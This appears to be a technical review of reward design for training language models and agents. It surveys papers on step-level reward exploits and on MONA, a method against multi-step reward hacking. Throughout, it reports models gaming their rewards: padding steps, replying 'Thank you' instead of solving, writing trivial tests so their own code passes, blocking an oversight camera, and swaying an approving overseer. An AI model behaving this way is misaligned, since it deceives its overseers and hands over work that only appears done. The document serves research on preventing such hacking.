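A model trained on a sum of scores can also learn to plan without solving anything. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Stop Summation* in which the model describes seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculates a value. They say this happens because the process reward model scores "thinking" steps higher than attempts at a solution, and summing widens the gap.

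The next table shows one of their failed solutions. When scores are summed, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The last column shows the credit under PURE, their alternative, which bases credit on the worst step. Both credit columns leave out the baseline that the algorithm normally subtracts.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
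| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum encourages all three thinking steps and discourages every solving step, including the good ones. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. PURE discourages the whole attempt, and the first wrong step most of all.

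In its pure form, the method maximises

$$\min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The sum of these weighted scores approaches the minimum as $T$ approaches zero. The table uses $T=1$, and most of the training used 0.1.

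On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the plain sum of step rewards collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the worst-step formula, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds. This is good evidence for the formula's effect, because the collapse also occurred when the reward included correct answers for some problems.

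Cheng and colleagues also tested the worst-step formula on three base models, but in that comparison they changed the source of the reward and kept the formula the same. The mixed reward used correct answers for only a tenth of the problems.

| Base model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
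| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Rewarding step scores alone did about as well as rewarding correct answers alone, and combining the two did best on all three models. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the gain from combining them came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The table uses the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't show any later collapse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but the five benchmark scores average 48.3%.

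### Collapse to one step, then to none

One version of PURE led the model to write its whole solution as a single step. The software splits solutions into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which subtracted the average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5, a five-step solution ends up with 0 and a single-step solution with 0.4. The researchers fixed this by averaging the baseline over a fixed maximum number of tokens.

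When training relied on step scores alone, the model eventually stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or returned nothing. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began at round 270. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you" as a harmless step without accounting for the missing solution. Adding the correct answers for a tenth of the problems to the training prevented this.

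The worst-step formula may contribute to the problem because leaving out a weak step can raise the minimum score, while adding a step can't. In the nine-step example, the full attempt has a worst score of −0.70, but the three thinking steps alone would have a worst score of 0.75. A polite reply with no mathematics has no weak step to lower its minimum.

The practical version of PURE doesn't quite rule out padding either. With $T = 0.1$, adding 100 steps that score 0.9 to a one-step solution that scores 0.5 would raise its total from 0.5 to 0.76. Cheng and colleagues don't report this exploit, but they did see a different kind of padding. When they doubled the weight of the step scores, Qwen2.5-7B began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer. Training collapsed at round 365, within five rounds of the first signs. Withholding the correct-answer reward from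 solutions detected as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

### Opposite exploits in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write too many steps under some reward formulas and too few under another. They trained it with a process reward model that explains its judgement of each step. Qwen marked its own steps with tags.

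With the formula that gives 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps, the number of steps rose steadily, which the paper calls step inflation. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at round 80 and 39 at round 270, with the correct answer of 70 both times. The longer solution opens with "we need to understand the problem" and uses nine steps to convert two numbers, while the earlier solution used two. It also includes 14 in a list of divisors greater than 16, an error corrected later in the solution. A wrong step reduces the reward by about 0.02 in a 19-step solution, but by only 0.01 in a 39-step one.

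This formula also gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Using only the final verdict worked better, averaging 41.1% on three benchmarks.

Step inflation was even stronger with a formula that credits a step only if its verdict matches the verdict on the whole solution. This filter had little effect because the process reward model found fewer of the mistakes as solutions grew longer.

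A third formula gives each correct step $1/K$ points and each wrong step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. It produced step reduction, in which the model put its whole solution inside one pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full point while several steps dilute it, but that is only part of the reason, because ten correct steps worth a tenth of a point each also add up to 1.

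The difference arises when the algorithm subtracts the average step reward from every step. Suppose 15 solutions have ten correct steps and one has a single correct step. The average step reward is then about 0.106. Subtracting it ten times leaves a ten-step solution with −0.06, while the single-step solution keeps 0.89. After dividing by the standard deviation, the opening of each long solution gets an advantage of −0.8 and the short solution gets +12.2. The final formula gives these advantages a weight of only 0.2, but the short solution still scores far higher. Cheng and colleagues found the same flaw in their baseline.

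### An agent that keeps looking

In agents, the corresponding exploit is to take more turns. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, an October study, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent could view frames, check audio and run commands for up to 100 turns before delivering a result. A judge model scored each turn as 1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for a mistake. The training added this to the reward for the finished edit:

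$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for turn $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores at that turn across attempts at the same task. The weight $\lambda$ started at 0.5. One version kept it there, and another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of the 50 in training.

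| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Ran out of budget | Overall score | Score on the longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Finished edit only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Turn reward kept | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| Turn reward removed | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 | 0.293 |

When the turn reward was kept, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it committed to a result. After update 30, the turn reward kept rising while the reward for finished edits fell. When the turn reward was removed, the agent still did much of the extra inspection and got the best overall score. Most of that benefit came from the longest task, which involves sound and transitions. On the other three tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained only on finished edits.

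This formula doesn't add up scores over turns, so an extra turn doesn't directly earn more, but the formula can still discourage finishing. Suppose that at turn 40, the agent looks at new footage in four attempts, scoring 1 each time, and writes out the result in four others, scoring 0 because the judge treats this as routine. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the turn reward raises the advantage of looking by 0.47 and lowers the advantage of finishing by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a rise from 0.3% to 44.1% in unfinished attempts is probably too large to be chance.

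### Rewards and penalties for tool calls

Simple rewards for tool use can also lead agents to take extra steps. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent was rewarded for making the tool calls in a reference solution, with no penalty for extra calls. It averaged 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. About half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its budget without answering. Adding a reward term for precision, the share of calls that were needed, brought the agent's average to within 0.1 calls of the reference average.

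*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the model made many redundant tool calls when any call earned a reward. When only calls that affected the answer earned a reward, the model made relatively few calls and explored less.

A penalty on tool calls can also lead a model to make too few. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a tool score that was perfect when the model made no calls, and the model learned never to use tools. The revised score is zero for no calls, perfect for one call, and lower with each further call. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead penalises only the calls that a judge model labels unnecessary.

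The same thing can happen when the units are arguments. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and rewarded it for covering the points in a human critique. It learned to write far too many points. A later version also rewarded precision, but after long training the model began repeating the same criticism.

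### Which remedies make the division irrelevant?

Two solutions that do the same work should get the same reward, however the model divides them into steps. Rewarding only the final result meets this standard, as long as the training doesn't discount per step or divide by length. Designers still have to control what counts as the result. Rahman and colleagues' models learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem they could solve, and the process reward model gave these responses full marks. The remedy was to require one answer with nothing after it.

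Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to keep using step scores. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. Adding good steps then earns nothing, but the model can still reduce its losses by merging bad ones. With a threshold of 0.5, two steps that score 0.2 and 0.3 lose a total of 0.5, while a single merged step that scores 0.2 loses only 0.3. Their Delta method uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The scores in the middle cancel out, so the total stays bounded however many steps there are. Both methods made training more stable.

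*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long software tasks, meets the standard more directly. It measures progress, $\Phi$, from the state of the files and rewards each step for the change in $\Phi$. These changes add up to the final progress, so the order and number of steps don't affect the total reward. A passing attempt gets $1+\lambda$, and a failing one gets $\lambda$ times its final progress.

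However, *Tev* changes the goal by design. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. A safe policy that always reaches 90% progress but never passes earns an average reward of 0.9, while a risky policy that passes 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.8. Training would favour the safe policy even though it never completes the task.

A reward can credit steps unfairly even when its total doesn't depend on the number of steps. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the first step its own score minus the final score, and gives each later step the change in score from the previous step. If the scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the credits are −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The credits always add up to zero, but the more the solution improves after the first step, the larger that step's penalty. If the same solution is written as a single step, it gets no penalty. The method uses this reward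 only in an early stage, before training on final answers.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) similarly bases each step's reward on how much the step changes the model's expected accuracy. Most steps don't change it, so the method also counts changes from the next few steps toward a step's reward. A filler step shortly before a real advance could therefore earn some reward.

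Other designers base the penalty on a count that stays the same however the model groups its actions. The penalty in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) counts tool calls instead of steps, so three calls made at once count the same as three in a row. It still limits the number of calls, as intended. On a task that needs four calls, the model can make six before the penalty begins.

### Does potential-based shaping meet the standard?

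Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of step reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be any estimate of how promising state $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*TACO* (2026), a method for training tool-using models, restates the proof. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

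$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, this leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.2 at the start of a task and 0.6 after the model finds a bug. The model gains 0.4 for finding the bug and loses 0.6 when it finishes, for a total of −0.2. Filler steps that leave the potential at 0.6 don't change the total. Even if a filler step wrongly raised the potential to 0.9, the model would gain 0.3 for that step but lose 0.9 at the end, so the total would still be −0.2.

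The extra reward from shaping therefore passes the test, but it can't fix an original reward that fails. A per-step discount still favours fewer steps, and if the original reward is a sum of positive step scores, the agent still gains just as much reward by adding unnecessary steps.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two conditions for turn-based agents: the shaping must use the same discount as the return, and the final potential must be zero. Mismatched discounts can turn a safe reward into one that favours more or fewer steps. Suppose the return uses a γ of 0.95 but the shaping omits it. At a potential of 0.9, the agent will lose 0.9 when the potential drops to zero at the end. Each filler step postpones that loss and reduces its weight by 5%, a gain of 0.045. If only the shaping includes γ, each filler step loses 0.045 instead.

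*SHAPE* (2026) breaks the first condition to discourage long reasoning. It discounts longer segments more heavily, until the discount factor reaches a fixed minimum, while ensuring that correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones. Because of that minimum, a model that controlled the segment boundaries could reduce the total discount by merging several long segments into one.

Sources seem to disagree about whether the standard guarantee holds for potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly. Both can be right, because the terms cancel if the same value is used for a state at the end of one step and the start of the next, but may not cancel if an update changes that value in between.

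The guarantee also applies to the best policy, not to what a particular algorithm learns. *TACO* treats it only as an argument for the form of its reward, because GRPO's normalisation changes how the reward enters training. In the bug example, one filler step gains 0.3 by wrongly raising the potential, and the matching loss comes only at the end. If each step gets credit only for its own change in potential, training can still reinforce that filler step.

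## Step size and reward hacking that takes several steps

Padding a solution with extra steps raises the reward directly, but other exploits need preparation. An agent can weaken a check on its work in one step and exploit the weakened check in a later one. Whether training reinforces the preparation depends on whether the early action gets credit for the later reward. That depends in turn on where one step ends and the next begins.

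### Where a step ends

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two categories. In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes an undesired action and gets a high reward for it, as when a chatbot flatters a user to earn a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, a policy gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, and that return requires at least two of the steps, none of which is enough on its own.

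In the paper's definition, a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. One turn of a language model is therefore usually one step, because the model gets neither between tokens. If a process reward model scored each paragraph of the reasoning, each paragraph would be a step.

The same behaviour can be a single-step or a multi-step hack, depending on how it is divided into steps. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, gets a score for the tests, then writes the program and gets a score for passing them. Writing weak tests so that the program will pass is a multi-step hack. If the model instead writes the tests and the program in one response and gets one score for both, the same text is a single-step hack and does the same harm.

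Farquhar and colleagues care about the distinction because they expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch. A longer sequence gives the agent more strategies to choose from. Early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that no human understands, where the reward is least reliable. They also suspect that several steps are harder to judge than one step of similar total length, because the agent can adapt its later steps to the responses it gets. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that a single action usually has less impact on the world, so a single-step hack is more likely to be useless than dangerous. This argument holds only if the designers have kept the steps small.

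### Training each step on its own reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ on all the rewards that follow:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right].$$

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains it only on

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^I_i + r^A_i\,\right].$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, and must make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take actions that help much later, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

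Dropping the later rewards is equivalent to setting γ to 0, which gives an effective horizon of one step. This γ applies per step as the paper defines it, not per token, so every token in a 500-token response still gets credit for the response's reward. If γ were 0 per token, only the last token would get credit.

A theorem in the paper identifies which quantities the agent has an incentive to control. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary training, paths run from the action at step $i$ through every later state in the episode to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the state at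 step $i$ and the two rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. It has no incentive to control later states because the only rewards they affect are later ones, which aren't part of its objective.

The approval is on that list, so the agent still gains by making its action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so a trained agent could still pursue a long plan for some other reason.

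### Writing tests and then passing them

The clearest experiment uses the example of tests and code, with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues cleaned up and extended an existing set of short Python problems, which gave them 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

In the first step, the agent reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and an expected output. A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1. It is instructed to check whether the inputs are valid and the outputs correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem well. In the second step, the agent writes a program and earns between 0 and 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The reward for the tests is weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

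Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for training to improve its solutions. They believe the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

Both methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step, and MONA didn't. A made-up case shows the effect. Suppose the agent's programs pass 70% of its tests when the tests are thorough and all of them when it repeats one trivial test, and suppose the tests get full marks either way. With γ at 1:

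| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for tests, ordinary training | Credit for tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test repeated | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA is indifferent.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. The agents with ordinary training earned more observed reward than the MONA agents but wrote programs that did worse on high-quality tests that the agents never saw. The paper shows these scores as training curves, without exact final values.

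The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were making fewer mistakes. But on a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 training steps, the agents had to write a program that sorts a list. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This program was shorter than one that sorts the list, so it also avoided some of the length penalty. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent's programs just returned a constant.

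The ordinary agent hacked even though it got a separate score for its tests. So scoring every step, as a process reward model does, doesn't remove the incentive to hack if the algorithm still passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

The MONA agent's good tests are harder to explain, since trivial ones should have earned full marks at the first step. Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, about this in a podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). Lindner gave two reasons. The model didn't tend to write trivial tests to begin with, and MONA didn't push it towards them. The scoring model also probably scored broader tests higher, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

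Such a version might even have favoured easy tests, because both agents sometimes got the expected output wrong in the transcripts, and mistakes are less likely when the tests are simple. The good result therefore seems to rely partly on a scoring model that marks down odd-looking tests. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human would also find ten identical tests strange, even without working out what they were for. But the scoring model can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both used it.

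MONA did not address hacks within the second step. Some agents wrote programs that listed each test's input and returned the matching output. The length penalty removed any net gain in reward from doing this.

In a second two-step task, about loan decisions, ordinary training again produced a multi-step hack and MONA did not. A third task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no useful comparison. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated learning set-up.

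### How the horizon changes behaviour in a small grid

The tasks with language models had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer horizons in a simple four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can earn a second point by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

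Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and earns 0.94 points, while the hack takes 16 moves and earns 1.84. An agent that counts rewards over all 50 moves should block the camera, but an agent that counts only the next six has nothing to gain from the second box when it makes its first move.

The experiment varied the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count towards an action, from 1 to 50. At every horizon, the approval came from the same policy, which always pushes in a single box and so avoids the hack. With a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera, despite receiving approval from the same source. Because that source already avoided the hack, the experiment didn't test an overseer who was unaware of it.

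Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without hacking. Without approval, short-horizon agents couldn't solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very inaccurate approval.

To test whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack, the researchers took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA, using PPO. It gave up the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. MONA therefore changed what training reinforced, even for an agent that already used the hack.

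Another variation made the hack longer. The grid contained four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Farquhar and colleagues infer that designers could use larger steps when a hack is more complicated. They add that designers have to be cautious because in practice they won't know how complicated the hack is.

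A horizon between one step and the whole episode gives a middle course. In a form where $M = 1$ gives MONA, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\gamma^k r^I_{i+k} + r^A_{i+M-1}\right].$$

Cutting off rewards after ten steps differs from lowering γ. With a γ of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight, so a large enough reward can still make a hack worthwhile. With the cut-off, that reward has no direct weight. It can still matter indirectly, because it shapes the agent's later actions, and those affect how much reward the earlier actions bring.

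A longer horizon doesn't always produce more reward, or more hacking. Suppose one path gives 1, 0 and 90 points over three steps, and another gives 0, 9 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. The paper gives an example with the same totals to show that no general guarantee is possible. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can carry out a long hack by accident if each move towards it happens to look good at the time. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

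### Choosing the size of a step

The grid experiments varied the horizon or the length of the hack, but an agent's step was always one move. The advice about step size therefore rests on reasoning, and these results support it only indirectly.

Most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. If a step is large enough to contain a whole hack, MONA gives no protection against it. Designers should therefore keep each step safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. A weak agent's steps could be long, but a strongly superhuman agent's might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short. If one turn were one step, a model that writes nearly all its code in a single turn, as GPT 5.4 typically did in *ProgramBench*, could write its tests and its program in the same step.

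Very small steps have drawbacks too. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 clicks to finish a task, and good work raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%. With one click per step, the overseer makes 1,000 judgements, and each step adds an average of 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. With 100 clicks per step, the overseer makes ten judgements, and each step adds an average of 5 points. An overseer whose forecasts are off by 2 points could often recognise a good 100-click step but would have almost no chance of recognising a good single click. Estimates of action values have the same problem when decision intervals become very short.

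Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". Someone replying in the discussion under their blog post applies this to an agent that operates a computer, and recommends grouping perhaps 100 actions into a step if each action is as small as clicking a button.

Treating a group of clicks as one step stretches the paper's definition, since the computer responds to every click. Each click in the group gets credit for what the whole group achieves, so the agent can still learn to use one click to set up a hack 50 clicks later. The auction experiment also treated a whole auction, with several rounds of bidding, as one unit. For oversight, the important quantity is the longest stretch over which training passes rewards back, whether the designers call it one step or many.

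Lindner argues for short stretches because they reduce the attack surface, the range of ways an agent could trick its overseer. An agent has far more ways to do this over ten steps than over one. When Filan asked which type of hacking was the greater worry for the future, Lindner said multi-step hacks would probably be more severe and much harder to fix, as long as developers keep training on long-term rewards.

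### Lost performance

An agent trained with MONA can't learn from the success of a plan that its overseer didn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Giving up such moves would also be pointless in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and the reward can't have the kind of errors MONA is meant to address.

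Two theorems support MONA. If the approval equals the true expected return under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected return under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state, so it can improve on imitation. Both proofs assume perfect forecasts and measure success by the task's own reward, which may be faulty.

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always earn less observed reward than one given ordinary training, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. Designers need a separate, trustworthy evaluation, such as the hidden tests in the coding experiment, to tell whether the agent is really worse. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered the risks still small enough to manage by watching for hacks and correcting the reward. They saw MONA as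 preparation for much more capable systems.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could forecast better by checking what happens after each action, but this can lead the agent to hack again. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and used the final score as the approval. The agent learned to hack because it could raise the score by influencing what the frozen model did.

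The paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only actions that would help them do so. The main experiments used a less restrictive method, in which the overseer judges how useful an action will be when the agent continues the task. A still less safe method relies on a prediction market, where traders might bet on a hack they expect to earn a high reward without revealing that it is a hack. In the least safe, the overseer watches the whole episode and adds up the actual rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

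Looking a little way ahead may be reasonable. The reply about computer use also suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, to prevent simple mistakes. But if a step contains 100 clicks, its immediate result could already include the effects of a hack.

### Can an agent with short-sighted training still plan?

Richard Ngo raised doubts about this kind of training in 2020, and Filan retells one using the example of an agent writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it because the finished book seems likely to sell well. But the book will be propaganda in favour of AI, and the overseer has either failed to foresee this or been won over by it. The approval then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though the agent is trained to optimise only one step ahead, so the agent has in effect hacked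 a reward that the overseer calculated by imagining the outcome.

The theorem implies that MONA doesn't remove this problem, since the agent still has an incentive to influence approval. Lindner answered a similar challenge earlier in the interview by saying that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest work. An agent might find a way to achieve that, but its later success wouldn't reinforce the attempt. This is an advantage over ordinary training, which reinforces a successful hack even if its first step looked slightly worse than the alternatives. It helps little when the overseer makes the same mistake every time, because the approval itself then reinforces the plan.

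Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An agent might similarly reason about its own future and choose an action now that commits it to a long plan, perhaps for a goal that differs from its reward. The blog post calls this a reasonable concern and credits it largely to discussions such as Ngo's. Training with MONA gives the agent no incentive to behave this way, but an agent that otherwise does its task well might do so anyway.

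### The 2026 reproduction

In March 2026, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used the same grid to test approval from a learned model. The first two rows of the table confirm the published contrast using result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, not new PPO training. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which doesn't use a neural network.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
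|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the learned approval, Heath trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task.

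This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run fits that description, since its average true return was −0.36 and an agent that wanders until the 50-move limit scores −0.5. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

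Heath's overseer also had an advantage, because one of its two models learned specifically to predict the hack. Whoever supplied the training examples had to know what the hack looked like, and MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge.

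## Consistency of behaviour over long tasks

Step size may also affect how reliably an agent completes a long task. An agent that takes many steps is not necessarily more likely to go wrong than one that takes few, because people can divide the same work into any number of steps.

### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The longest task it can complete with success rate $s$ then has this many steps:

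$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task about as often.

With 99% accuracy, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Grouping the steps into larger ones changes nothing:

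| How the work is divided | Steps | Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per step | 100 | 99% | 37% |
| Ten operations per step | 10 | 90% | 37% |
| Everything in one step | 1 | 37% | 37% |

In the second row, the agent's 50% limit has dropped from 69 steps to 7, but it can do as much work as before.

Regrouping operations into larger or smaller steps matters only if it changes how often the agent makes mistakes, what it observes along the way or whether it can correct itself. If the agent completes each group of ten operations with 95% accuracy instead of 90%, its chance of completing the whole task rises to 60%. If instead a perfect check follows every step and the agent may redo a failed step once, it succeeds 99% of the time with 100 small steps and 91% with ten large ones, because a large step is more likely to fail twice.

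The same condition applies to the theory of frame-skip, in which longer steps give the agent fewer chances to go wrong. Longer steps help there only if the agent's error at each decision grows more slowly than the length of the step.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a long task when they are told exactly what to do. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57.

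The experimenters could set the number of turns and the number of words per turn separately. Each word requires one lookup and one addition. The paper calls these two operations together a step, so one turn can contain several steps.

The first experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each turn contained one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

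Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the total while also looking up values.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

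The simple model assumes constant accuracy, but the tested models became less accurate as the turns went on. This could happen because long conversations are harder to process, or because a model is more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning.

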